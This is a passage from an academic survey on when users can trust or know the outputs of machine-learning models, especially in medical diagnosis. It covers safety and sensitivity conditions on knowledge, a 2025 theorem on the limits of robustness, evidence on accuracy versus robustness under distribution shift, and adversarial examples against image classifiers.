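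The clinic can therefore protect itself by keeping attackers away from its images instead of finding a model that resists them. Vandenburgh makes an exception for settings where nobody can secure the inputs and attackers are likely to be sophisticated, such as face recognition and the detection of automated accounts on social media. In those settings, the model itself may have to be adversarially robust.

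Trusting a model can make attacks more likely. Suppose an altered photograph costs €500 to prepare and earns €10,000 if the insurer pays without checking. If the insurer checks 96% of claims, and a check always exposes the fraud, an attack earns €400 on average, less than it costs. If the insurer starts accepting every output unchecked, an attack earns €10,000. Attacks may therefore have been rare in the past only because people were still checking.

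Vandenburgh uses a case by Christoph Kelp to discuss a different problem, an attacker with a single target. An enemy plans to set a clock to 8:22 before his victim looks at it, unless it is already 8:22. She happens to look at 8:22, so he leaves the clock alone. Vandenburgh thinks she knows the time, because one enemy hardly changes how often clocks are wrong.

In a hospital, the enemy might be a hacker who wants one patient to be falsely diagnosed with cancer. He checks her image, finds that it already shows cancer, and does nothing. By Vandenburgh's reasoning, her doctor can still know that she has cancer. Someone who thinks, as Williamson does, that knowledge allows no close possibility of error could say that the doctor was only lucky. The risk to this patient would not be visible in an average over all the hospital's patients.

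### Doctors who cannot check the output

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about doctors. In their main case, an AI system predicts the risk that a patient's breast cancer will return. Her doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but he cannot see how it works or check its output. The system might also be malfunctioning, and a mistake could have serious consequences. Schmidt and colleagues argue that these facts together prevent him from knowing that its prediction is correct, and that if he believes the prediction and it is correct, his belief is true only by luck.

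They support this with their own version of the safety condition, Safety\*, which depends on how easily the belief could have been false relative to the doctor's perspective. Vandenburgh's version depends on what the model would do in nearby cases, whether or not the doctor can find out.

Suppose two hospitals have the same system and both display a risk of 4%. One system works properly, but a fault makes the other display 4% for every patient. Both doctors have the same evidence. On Vandenburgh's version, the doctor with the working system may know his patient's risk, provided such a fault was unlikely. On Safety\*, he apparently does not, because as far as he can tell, his system might be the faulty one.

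The fault would be hard to find even years later. A single patient whose cancer returns does not refute a prediction of 4%. Suppose the faulty system predicts a 4% risk for each of 1,000 women, when 500 have a risk of 1% and 500 a risk of 7%. About 40 cancers will return, five in the first group and 35 in the second, which matches the overall prediction. The hospital would have to compare different groups of patients to notice the fault.

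The argument may rule out too much. A doctor cannot check a blood count by looking at the patient, the laboratory's analyser can malfunction, and serious decisions depend on the result. If these facts rule out knowledge of a cancer risk, they seem to rule out knowledge of a blood count too. Laboratory staff test the analyser on samples whose contents they know, and hospitals can likewise test an opaque system on patients whose outcomes they know. The remaining difference is that laboratory staff understand the analyser, so they have a better idea of how it fails and when to check it.

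In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) makes a related reply about AI in science. Even research done entirely by people involves uncertainty, because any conclusion that goes beyond the data may be wrong. Requiring full transparency from AI before trusting its outputs may therefore set an unusually high standard. This reply is stronger against a general demand for transparency than against Schmidt and colleagues' case, where the doctor has to make a serious decision about one patient and has no second experiment to wait for.

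Greater transparency could still help a doctor know more. *Critical Engagement* argues that it lets doctors treat a model somewhat as they would a human colleague, by assessing the reasons for its judgment and revising their own. A doctor who learned that the mark in the corner had determined model B's diagnosis would have good reason to reject that diagnosis. But with a model like x + 0.3xy, the same kind of explanation might lead her to reject a correct and safe output.

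### Safe beliefs from an app

Grindrod argues that beliefs based on algorithms can meet the conditions philosophers have proposed for knowledge. In one of his examples, Google Maps warns a driver about a traffic jam on his usual road home. The app estimates traffic from the positions and speeds of phones. The warning would be false only if many phones on the road were moving as if in a jam when there was none. Grindrod considers this a remote possibility, so the driver's belief is safe.

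He adds that the algorithm could not easily have worked differently, but this gives little support, because a fixed algorithm, such as Model B, can produce unsafe outputs when its inputs vary. Whether the warning is safe depends on what else could easily have been happening on the road. Grindrod mentions that Google Maps can recognize a running event from a dense crowd of phones moving at jogging pace. On the day of a street procession, phones could easily be moving slowly without a traffic jam, so the warning is safe only if the app can distinguish a procession from a jam.

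Grindrod gets mixed results for sensitivity, the condition that a person would not hold the belief if it were false. When Google Translate gives "idiot" for the German word *Dummkopf*, a belief based on the translation is sensitive, because if the word had meant something else, the texts the app learned from would have been different, and so would the translation. He cannot tell whether a belief based on the traffic warning is sensitive, because the closest situation without a jam might be heavy traffic that the app mistakes for one. A cancer detector designed to miss as few cases as possible will give more false alarms, so a patient who tests positive might have received the same result without having cancer. Developers could reduce the false alarms, but the detector would then miss more cancers.

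Grindrod, like Sosa with the rubbish chute, does not think that insensitivity rules out knowledge. He cites Jonathan Vogel's example of a spectator who seems to know that 60 golfers will not all get a hole in one on a very difficult hole.

The SARS example shows that the choice between sensitivity and safety matters. Suppose a patient in the first hospital has COVID-19. If she had not caught it, she would most likely have been free of SARS too, and the model's output would have been "no COVID-19". A doctor's belief in her actual diagnosis is therefore sensitive, but on Vandenburgh's view it is unsafe, because the doctor could easily have been looking at a SARS patient's X-ray.

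Grindrod and Vandenburgh both think that models can provide knowledge, and Grindrod's examples make Vandenburgh's standard look achievable. The two disagree about beliefs that fall short of that standard. Grindrod would let people act on a justified belief, whereas Vandenburgh would have them keep inquiring.

### Do these conditions fit statistics?

Developers evaluate models with statistical tests, which may not fit well with conditions about nearby worlds. Grote and colleagues raise this worry and trace it to Conor Mayo-Wilson's 2018 work. One problem is that sensitivity can allow a person to know something but not its obvious consequences, as the brain in a vat example showed. Mayo-Wilson argued that using classical statistical tests naively leads to similar failures.

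For example, suppose a model gets 917 of 1,000 test images right, and its developer wants to know whether its true accuracy is above 90%. If it were exactly 90%, the probability of a score of 917 or more would be about 4%. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so the test supports the claim that accuracy is above 90%. A colleague instead tests whether accuracy is different from 90%, in either direction. She must also count equally extreme low scores, which raises the probability to about 8%. Her test therefore does not support the claim that accuracy is different from 90%, even though that claim follows from the developer's.

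The example shows that having a test support a claim differs from knowing the claim, because the support did not carry over to an obvious consequence. Both tests may still be useful. But Vandenburgh's argument requires users to be in a position to know that outputs are true, so he needs to explain how they get from test results to knowledge, which a list of passed tests does not do.

Gardiner and Zaharatos (2022) compared sensitivity with the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. Roughly, a claim passes a severe test if it does well on a test that would probably have exposed it if it were false. They suggested that Mayo had developed a sensitivity account without seeing it as one. In *Sensitivity and Severity*, Mayo (2023) replied that her account deliberately guards against false conclusions, and that statistical methods supply the tools for doing so.

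Severity is easy to apply to model B. Suppose the hospital tests it on 2,000 images, all from scanner X, and the model gets 99.5% right. The model has passed a severe test of the claim that it works on scanner X, but not of the claim that it works on both scanners, because the score would have been the same however badly it did on scanner Y. The hospital can see this by asking which errors its test could have caught, without measuring the distance between possible worlds.

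### Acting on probabilities

Doctors often have to act before they know what is wrong with a patient. In the hospital with 60 SARS patients, a doctor who sees "COVID-19" on the screen does not know that the patient has it. But all 160 patients with that output have either COVID-19 or SARS, both of which are infectious, so she can safely believe that this patient has one of the two and isolate him.

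Choosing a drug is harder. Suppose a drug does good worth b to a patient with COVID-19 and harm worth h to a patient with SARS. If p is the probability of COVID-19, giving the drug does more good than harm on average when:

p × b > (1 − p) × h, or p > h / (b + h)

If the good is four times as great as the harm, the doctor should give the drug whenever p is above 20%, so the 62.5% in the first hospital is enough. If the harm is nine times as great as the good, p has to be above 90%. She should then order another test in the first hospital, but could give the drug immediately in the hospital with one SARS patient, where p is 99%. In each case, the probability and the consequences determine what she should do, whether or not she knows the diagnosis.

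Vandenburgh can answer that a doctor who prescribes the drug at 62.5% is treating the output as evidence rather than accepting it as true, so she is not trusting it by his definition. This is a fair reply, but it means his requirement may not apply to much of what doctors do with a model's output.

He could also say that the doctor needs to know the probability itself. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, makes a similar demand when it asks whether a system's probability can reasonably be treated as knowledge for a particular decision and patient. The demand has some force, because a doctor who moves from the second hospital to the first and still assumes a probability of 99% will give the more dangerous drug to 60 people with SARS. A distribution shift can therefore lead to bad decisions even when nobody claims to know a diagnosis. But the doctor doesn't need to know the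 exact figure. For the drug with a threshold of 20%, any estimate between 21% and 100% leads to the same decision.

Other accounts of trust in AI do not require knowledge of each output. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* takes a reliabilist approach to credences, or degrees of belief, using the example of a physician who considers a sepsis-prediction system trustworthy. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) holds that people can rationally defer to a system that has proved reliable, suits the subject and discloses its limitations. On this account, users can also be right to distrust a system with a poor track record or opaque training data.

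How much a doctor needs to know about an algorithm, beyond its good record, may depend on the decision. Funer (2022) argues that accurate results are enough for some medical decisions, but that others require extensive insight into the output because they involve value judgments. Holm (2023) defends the view that doctors need an explanation of each output over the view that validation against established standards is enough. Neither an explanation nor knowledge of the risk would settle whether a patient should have chemotherapy to reduce a 4% chance of recurrence, since two well-informed patients could reasonably choose differently.

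*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* describes the test in negligence law as whether a doctor's decision-making as a whole fell short of what people could reasonably expect in the circumstances, so knowledge is not the test here either. A doctor could in principle be liable for *not* using a high-performing system if it would probably have prevented a misdiagnosis. But the paper also lists the systems' opacity and their unreliability in real hospitals as barriers to use, so a good test score alone would not make it unreasonable to go without one.

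## The 2025 proof that strict robustness permits only trivial behaviour

Vandenburgh's safety condition requires a model's output to be true in similar situations. Engineers often test a simpler condition, that the output stays the same when the input changes slightly. In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, which the journal *Synthese* published online in December 2025, Hornischer (2026) proved that, on the most common definition of robustness, a model can have this stability everywhere only if its behaviour is trivial.

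### A classifier on a line

Suppose a model's input is a number from 0 to 1, and the model outputs "yes" for anything above 0.5 and "no" for everything else. A user decides to trust its "yes" only if it is robust wherever it occurs, meaning that whenever an input gets "yes", every input less than 0.1 away must get "yes" too. The input 0.55 fails this test, because 0.46 is 0.09 away and gets "no".

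A different rule would not help. Suppose a model outputs "yes" for 0.9 and its "yes" passes the test. It must then output "yes" for 0.81, which is 0.09 away. The test applies to 0.81 as well, so 0.72 must also get "yes", and then 0.63, 0.54 and so on down to 0. The same argument works upwards, so inputs above 0.9 get "yes" too. A smaller margin only adds steps. A model whose "yes" is robust in this sense therefore outputs "yes" for every input or for none.

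The argument does not depend on the model's accuracy. If the right answer also changes at 0.5, the model is never wrong, and it could pass the test only by making mistakes. For example, a program that reports a fever above 38 °C should change its output somewhere between 37.98 °C and 38.05 °C.

Hornischer's version covers images and assumes that any realistic image can be changed gradually into any other while staying realistic throughout. This is plausible for handwritten digits, since a 1 can be gradually bent into a 7. Under this assumption, if "similar" means closer than some fixed distance, any behaviour that is robust wherever it occurs must occur on every image or on none.

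Other researchers had noticed the problem earlier. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, remarked that no model can be robust at every point unless it is "entirely degenerate". Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, proved this for models with continuous inputs and illustrated it with a classifier that takes a single number as input. It classified all five of its training points correctly and learned a cut-off of about 0.695. The nearest training point was 0.7, so a test on the training points would find the model robust to any change smaller than about 0.005. But for an input at the cut-off, even an arbitrarily small change can alter the classification.

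Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that nobody can certify the robustness of such a model. This is true of robustness at every input, but the result about the point 0.7 alone is still correct.

### When the inputs have gaps

The step-by-step argument works only if the inputs are close enough together for small steps to connect them. Suppose that no input between 0.45 and 0.6 occurs. The gap is 0.15 wide, so no step shorter than 0.1 can cross it, and the model with its cut-off at 0.5 passes the test. Hornischer describes the general case using clusters. Two inputs belong to the same cluster if a chain of small steps connects them. A robust behaviour must be the same throughout a cluster but can differ between clusters.

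Some image collections do have wide gaps between classes. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured four of them, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value. In a set of handwritten digits, the closest training images of different digits were 0.737 apart, while researchers typically tested changes of up to 0.1. In all four collections, the gap was at least three times the usual test change after Yang and colleagues excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images. They also proved that if classes are at least twice as far apart as the size of a change, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to that size around every example.

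The gaps are also wide when distance combines the differences across all pixels, as in Hornischer's example, where the threshold is 0.1. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives the smallest distance between classes as 3.03 for handwritten digits and 0.90 for traffic signs.

These figures offer limited reassurance because any finite collection has gaps. If a developer tests the classifier on the line only at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, every possible rule passes, because no two test inputs are within 0.1 of each other. Similarly, a collection of 10,000 digits may contain nothing halfway between a 1 and a 7, but somebody will eventually write one. The theorem depends on which inputs could turn up, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples.

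Similarity can also be defined by something other than distance. Hornischer mentions a model for loan decisions in which two applications count as similar if they are identical except for a protected attribute such as gender. A chain of similar applications then never connects two that differ in any other way. The model has to treat similar applications alike, but it can still approve some people and reject others. The hospital could likewise count two images as similar only if they show the same patient on scanner X and scanner Y. A model could then be perfectly robust without giving every patient the same diagnosis.

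### Four principles

Hornischer's main theorem shows what follows from four principles that any definition of "robustly" might be expected to satisfy. It doesn't choose a definition, and it doesn't use distances or gradual changes. In the table, φ is a behaviour, such as outputting "yes", and Rφ means that the model shows φ robustly. (Hornischer writes a box instead of R.) "Somewhere" means on at least one input.

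| Principle | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Factivity | If the model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows that behaviour | Rφ → φ |
| Robustness | If the model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly | φ → Rφ |
| Countermodels | If a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, it is robustly absent on some input | not-φ → somewhere R(not-φ) |
| Moore-closure | If φ is trustworthy, so is the behaviour "φ, or robustly not φ" | If φ is trustworthy, so is (φ or R(not-φ)) |

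*Countermodels* allows for borderline cases. A model's label for a scrawl may switch between 1 and 7, but there should be some image, such as a clear 2 or a black square, that it stably does not label as a 7. Without any such image, the model arguably wouldn't deserve trust when it output "7".

Moore-closure concerns the behaviour "φ, or robustly not φ", which means that no small change can trick the model into φ, because the model either already shows φ or stably lacks it. Hornischer reasons that if people can trust the model's "7", they should also be able to trust that nobody can easily trick it into outputting "7". The name comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who is associated with sentences like "It is raining, but I do not know it".

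The theorem states that these four principles, together with some basic rules of logic, imply the following for every trustworthy behaviour:

not-R(not-φ) ↔ Rφ

If "robustly" means "on all similar inputs", the left side is true when the model shows φ on at least one similar input, and the right side is true when it shows φ on all of them. A trustworthy behaviour therefore has no boundary, because at a boundary the model shows the behaviour on some similar inputs but not on others.

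### The proof and its relatives

Hornischer adapted the proof from Fitch's paradox, an argument about whether every truth can be known. Suppose the sentence "the coin landed heads and nobody knows it" is true. Nobody could know that it is true, because anyone who did would know that the coin landed heads, which would make the second half false. So if every truth can be known, there are no unknown truths. Frederic Fitch published the argument in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability*, he had learned it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, who turned out to be the logician Alonzo Church.

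The version for robustness replaces "known" with "robust". Suppose that "yes" is a trustworthy behaviour and that it has a boundary. The proof goes as follows:

1. Some input gets "no" although a similar input gets "yes", as 0.46 does on the line. A small change can trick the model there.
2. By Moore-closure, "no small change can trick the model into 'yes'" is also a trustworthy behaviour. It is absent at 0.46.
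3. By Countermodels, it must be *robustly* absent on some input, z. At z and at every input similar to z, the model outputs "no" and yet a small change can trick it into "yes".
4. But if every input similar to z gets "no", no small change to z can produce "yes". This contradicts step 3.

On the line, z cannot exist because small changes can trick the model into "yes" only for inputs above 0.4 and up to 0.5, a strip 0.1 wide. For z to work, every input within 0.1 of it on either side would have to lie in that strip, but those inputs span a width of 0.2.

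This rules out any "no" with a "yes" nearby, and the Robustness principle rules out any "yes" with a "no" nearby, so there can be no boundary between the two answers.

Hornischer points out that the simpler step-by-step proof resembles an argument by Timothy Williamson. A woman feels cold at dawn and slowly warms up until she feels hot at noon. Suppose that whenever she feels cold, she can know it. Williamson holds that she can know this at one moment only if she still feels cold a millisecond later, because otherwise her belief could too easily have been wrong. Repeating the step millions of times leads to the absurd result that she feels cold at noon. According to Smithies, the argument is meant to show that only trivial conditions are "luminous", meaning that whenever they hold, a person can know it.

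Srinivasan (2013) writes in *Are We Luminous?* that most of Williamson's opponents reject the claim about the next millisecond. In *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, De Rizzo (2025) argues that Williamson's argument may work against the luminosity of knowledge but does not extend straightforwardly to belief. Critics of Hornischer's simpler argument cannot reject the corresponding step, because it follows from the definition of robustness and not from a claim about the mind. They have to deny that trust requires this kind of robustness.

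### Three readings of "robustly"

Hornischer tries out three definitions. To keep them simple, he temporarily counts a behaviour as trustworthy if it is robust wherever it occurs.

The first is *uniform* robustness, which requires the same margin at every input, like the 0.1 on the line. It satisfies all four principles, so it permits only trivial behaviour. This is harmless if the classes form separate clusters, but in many tasks, cases with different right answers lie very close together. Hornischer therefore considers uniform robustness too strong.

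*Non-uniform* robustness requires only that each input have some margin, however small. On the line, the margin is 0.001 for the input 0.501 and 0.00001 for 0.50001. Every "yes" has a margin, so "yes" is robust without being trivial. The principle that fails is Countermodels. An arbitrarily small change can now flip the model's answer only at exactly 0.5, which gets "no" while inputs arbitrarily close to it get "yes". The neighbours of 0.5 do not share this weakness, so the weakness is never robust.

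Giving up Countermodels loses little here. The behaviour "yes" still has plenty of good counterexamples, such as 0.2, which stably gets "no". The principle fails only for the more contrived behaviour of being impossible to trick. A more serious problem is that a model can easily count as robust. Suppose a network gives each image a score and outputs "stop sign" if the score is above 0.9. In a typical network, the score changes continuously with the pixels, so an image that scores 0.92 will still score above 0.9 after any sufficiently small change. Every such network therefore counts as robust, however its developers trained it, even though the changes it tolerates could be smaller than any difference a computer can store. Hornischer concludes that this definition is too weak.

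In an extreme case, a model divides the line into 1,000 stripes, each 0.001 wide, and labels them alternately "yes" and "no". If the edges of the stripes get "no", every "yes" input has some margin. But a random shift of up to 0.1 would change the output about half the time.

One advantage of non-uniform robustness is that a user doesn't have to choose among the usual ways of measuring the distance between two images. They give different distances, but an image that has *some* margin under one of them has some margin under the others.

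### High probability instead of a margin

The third definition is *probabilistic*. Inputs are drawn at random, with those closest to the actual input the most likely to be drawn. A behaviour is robust at the actual input if the probability of drawing an input with that behaviour is above a threshold, τ.

On the line, suppose the draws follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and τ is 2/3. For the input 0.55, about 69% of draws get "yes", so its "yes" is robust, but for 0.51 only about 54% do, so its "yes" is not. This test is more forgiving than a fixed margin of 0.1, which 0.55 failed, but some of the model's "yes" answers are still not robust.

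Probabilistic robustness violates Factivity, because a probable behaviour may be absent in the actual case. Hornischer gives the example of a language model asked for an interesting fact about Paris. If 95% of its possible answers contain the word "Paris", the model mentions Paris robustly, even when its actual answer leaves the word out. This violation does not avoid the theorem, which needs only a weaker form of Factivity. The weaker form holds if τ is at least one half and each input has a probability of at least 1 − τ of being drawn from its own distribution.

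Avoiding triviality therefore requires dropping another principle. Hornischer uses a model with two inputs, *a* and *b*, to show that this is possible. The model shows a behaviour p on *a* but not on *b*, and τ is again 2/3.

| Actual input | Chance of drawing *a* | Chance of drawing *b* | Does the model show p? | Is this robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3/4 | 1/4 | Yes | Yes, because 3/4 is above 2/3 |
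| *b* | 1/2 | 1/2 | No | No, because 1/2 is below 2/3 |

The behaviour p is robust on the only input where it occurs, so it counts as trustworthy. It is not trivial, because *b* is a borderline case where p is as likely as not. Countermodels fails, because p is not robustly absent on either input.

The example proves that the definition can avoid triviality, but it is an odd example of a trustworthy model. In the digit case, there would be no image that the model stably does not call a 7, and Hornischer had argued that such a model would not deserve trust. Adding a third input, *c*, would fix this. Suppose the model does not show p on *c*, and a draw from *c* always returns *c*. Then p is robustly absent on *c*, and Countermodels fails only for "no small change can trick the model into p", as it did under the non-uniform definition.

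Hornischer considers the probabilistic definition promising but unfinished. One difficulty is that two behaviours can each be robust while their combination is not. If each has a probability of 3/4, both pass a threshold of 2/3, but the probability of both together can be as low as 1/2.

### Letting people mark the clear cases

The non-uniform definition was too weak because it accepted any region around an input, however narrow. The regions that count form a *topology* if they meet certain conditions. The usual topology on the line, the Euclidean topology, includes every interval that excludes its end points, no matter how short. Hornischer suggested that a topology closer to human judgments of similarity might do better.

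Pichler and Tagliaferri took up this suggestion in *Robust Classification in ML* (July 2026). They agree that the Euclidean topology labels too many models robust. They propose that a person mark the clear cases of a category, such as stop signs that any driver would recognize. The list then contains the marked regions and only those others that the mathematical conditions require. A classification is robust at an input if some region on the list contains that input and every input in that region has the same classification.

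The paper illustrates this with eight images of digits. The model classifies five as 8s and three as 7s, and a person marks three of the 8s as clear. The list then has only three entries: the empty region, the three clear 8s, and all eight images. The three clear 8s are robustly classified, but the other two 8s are borderline, and no 7 is robustly classified because nobody marked one. The model also classifies only the three clear 8s as having two clear circles, so that classification is robust too, although nobody marked it.

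This definition no longer makes every continuous network robust. Pichler and Tagliaferri prove that their list is the smallest that respects the person's markings, so it adds no robustness beyond what those markings require. The markings record which outputs *should* survive small changes, but someone still has to check whether they do. For larger problems, they suggest training the model on an extra label, such as "robust 8", so that it learns which cases are clear. The mathematics does not guarantee that the extra label will itself resist adversarial examples.

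### What the theorem rules out

The theorem concerns behaviours that are robust on every input where they occur, so individual outputs can still have a wide margin. On the line, every input of 0.6 or more keeps its "yes" under any change smaller than 0.1, and every input of 0.4 or less keeps its "no". If inputs are spread evenly, that covers 80% of them. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) accordingly treats verification as finding how far a given test input is from the nearest point where the output changes.

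Problems return if a user also requires every similar input to have a margin. The outputs with a margin of 0.1 begin at 0.6, but 0.6 has neighbours without one. Requiring those neighbours to have the margin too moves the starting point to 0.7, and further rounds move it to 0.8, 0.9 and 1. No outputs remain after the sixth round. A user who only wants to know whether a particular output would survive a small change can stop after the first round, the original margin of 0.1.

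Developers can also change the requirement. Leino and colleagues let a model abstain, and require only that no two similar inputs get different answers. If the model on the line abstains from 0.45 to 0.55, it passes for changes of up to 0.1, because moving from "no" to "yes" requires a larger change. This is consistent with Hornischer's theorem, because the behaviour "yes" still has a boundary, but the model abstains on the other side of it instead of answering "no". The drawbacks are that a tenth of evenly spread inputs get no answer, and that a model that always abstained would also pass.

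*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) compromises differently, requiring stability only for outputs above a certain level of confidence. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), there is no agreed definition of *global* robustness, meaning robustness across all inputs. The theorem is a good reason to reject one demanding definition, but it does not show that no model deserves trust. Williamson took a similar view of Fitch's proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called it an "embarrassment" for philosophers who had overlooked a simple counterexample to their theories, rather than a paradox.

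Hornischer compares his Robustness principle with the safety condition on knowledge, but safety does not require an output to stay the same, so even a user who requires safety can accept the theorem. If the right answer changes at exactly 0.5, every output of the model on the line is true and therefore safe, although the "yes" for 0.55 is not robust.

Suppose the right answer changes at 0.52 instead. The model is then wrong about inputs above 0.5 and up to 0.52, so its correct "yes" for 0.55 is unsafe if the input could easily have been 0.51. But its "yes" is safe for inputs of 0.62 or more, as long as only inputs less than 0.1 away could easily have come up. Every "no" is also safe, because the model never outputs "no" when the right answer is "yes". Vandenburgh can therefore keep requiring safe outputs without requiring a model whose outputs never change.

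## Do more accurate models become more robust? Evidence from 2019 to 2026

Models A and B had the same accuracy under the old mix of scanners, so the hospital couldn't use that score to tell which one was robust. But developers usually compare models with different scores. If the most accurate models were also the most robust to new conditions, a hospital could buy the one with the highest score and worry much less about robustness.

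More accurate models have generally done better under many changes in data that weren't designed to fool them. The pattern is much weaker for some moves from one hospital to another, and it can reverse when someone attacks the model.

### Re-made tests and straight lines

In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could and ran existing models on the new photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order as before.

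The stable ranking was surprising because developers had reused the old test set for years. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If developers had fitted their models to the old test's quirks, the newest models should have lost most of their advantage on fresh photographs.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under other changes, using more than 3,000 trained models. They tested each model on held-out data from its original source and on data from a changed source, then plotted the second score against the first. The points often fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the second score that the line accounts for.

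| Original data | Changed data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Re-made ImageNet test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Small images in ten categories (CIFAR-10) | A re-made test (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras; models first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras; models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

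The satellite result is especially encouraging because the change was real and the researchers scored each model on the region of the world where it did worst. On the tests with clear lines, older methods such as nearest neighbours, which classifies an image by finding similar ones, fell on the same line as deep neural networks. Making a network larger, training it longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it only along that line.

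This also means that most ways of improving a model added no robustness beyond what its accuracy already predicted. Rohan Taori and colleagues named robustness beyond that prediction "effective robustness" in 2020, after testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Most techniques meant to make models robust produced little of it under natural changes in the images. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes helped, but much of the accuracy gap remained.

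### A higher score or a smaller drop?

A straight line shows that more accurate models do better after a change, but not that they are more robust, which here means losing less accuracy. If every model lost 12 points on the new test, the results would fall on a perfectly straight line, but the best model would be no more robust than the worst.

The slope of the line relating accuracy on the old test to accuracy on the new one determines how much smaller the drop is for a more accurate model. On the re-made ImageNet test, a model that was ten points more accurate on the old photographs was about 11 points more accurate on the new ones, so its drop was only one point smaller. Recht and colleagues found a steeper slope of 1.7 on a re-made CIFAR-10 test, where a five-point advantage became 8.5 points, making the drop 3.5 points smaller.

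Even the size of the drop depends on how one measures it. Miller and colleagues got straighter lines by converting each accuracy to a point on a bell curve (the probit transform), which spreads out the scores near 0% and 100%. On this scale, 84% is about 1, 95% about 1.64 and 99% about 2.33. Suppose a change of hospital lowers every model by exactly 1 on this scale:

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Errors multiply by about |
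|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 50% | 34 | 3 |
| 95% | 74% | 21 | 5 |
| 99% | 91% | 8 | 9 |

A hospital that will tolerate a loss of ten points should call only the third model robust. But that model's errors have increased ninefold, so staff who planned to correct one error per 100 patients will face nine. Both descriptions are legitimate because Freiesleben and Grote's definition doesn't specify which distance to use. The third model is the best choice for a patient in either hospital.

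### A new hospital where the line breaks

Mathematics does not guarantee a line at all. The standard theory that Miller and colleagues cite only limits how much a model's accuracy can change, using a measure of how different the two sources are:

|accuracy on old source − accuracy on new source| ≤ distance between the sources

When the share of the hospital's images taken on scanner X fell from 95% to 50%, this distance (the total variation distance) was 45 points, because 45% of the images moved from one scanner to the other. Model B lost 40.5 points and model A lost none. Both results are within the limit, so the hospital can't use the limit to decide which model to buy.

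Miller and colleagues found a medical case with nearly this much variation. The models had to decide whether a small patch from a slide of breast cancer tissue contained tumour. The researchers trained them on slides from some hospitals and tested them on slides from another, which stained and imaged its tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

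Large differences remained when the researchers averaged each kind of model over ten training runs, so chance variation between runs does not fully explain them. Training the models on ImageNet first did not strengthen the link between the two scores. Strongly altering the training images to make them more varied reduced the differences considerably but did not eliminate them.

In 2022, Damien Teney and colleagues argued that researchers could also miss cases where models with higher accuracy on familiar data have lower accuracy on new data. Ordinary training tends to produce models that rely on similar features, so a plot of these models may show a neat upward line but leave out quite different solutions to the same task. When Teney's team deliberately trained models to rely on different features, some models for the tissue task did worse at the familiar hospitals but better at the new one.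 This resembles the earlier choice between relying on the marker in the corner and relying on the shadow on the lung.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mistakes in the labels can produce this reversal too. If someone has labelled a healthy patient's image "ill", a model can fit that example only by using something other than the signs of disease. A flexible model may pick up many small, irrelevant features to do this. These features do little harm on images from the original source, but they can badly distort the output when their values differ in images from elsewhere. The paper proved that the resulting errors can be large for a simple type of model, and found conditions in which models that are more accurate on the old source tend to be less accurate on the new one. This matters for hospitals because medical labels often contain mistakes.

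A strong correlation between accuracy and robustness in past tests is useful evidence about similar changes in the data, but a hospital has to know that its own change is similar. Results on a re-created collection of photographs are little evidence of how a model will perform on slides from a laboratory that uses a different stain.

### When accuracy depends on fragile features

Adversarial examples are the clearest case of conflict between accuracy and robustness. In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues described a simple situation where a model has to give up one to get the other. The numbers below illustrate one version of it.

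The right answer is +1 or −1. The model receives one strong feature, which equals the right answer 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 when the answer is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1, so its sign is correct only about 51% of the time.

Averaging the weak features cancels most of the noise. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so the signal of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero. A model that goes by the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time, easily beating a model that uses the strong feature.

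Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. This is tiny compared with the noise in any one feature, but shifting all the weak features in the wrong direction moves their average from 0.03 to −0.03. The accuracy of the model that uses them falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. The model that uses the strong feature stays at 95%, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no cleverer combination avoids the problem in this setting. With these figures, any model that is at least 99% accurate on ordinary cases is right at most 19% of the time under attack. But the proof depends on the setting, and Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the classes in several real image collections are far enough apart for some model to be both accurate and robust, although training may not find it.

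In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use weak features like these. They altered photographs very slightly so that a network would misclassify them, for example by mistaking a dog for a cat, and then labelled each photograph with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the pictures simply looked mislabelled. They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. In one version with ten categories, the new network classified about 63% correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

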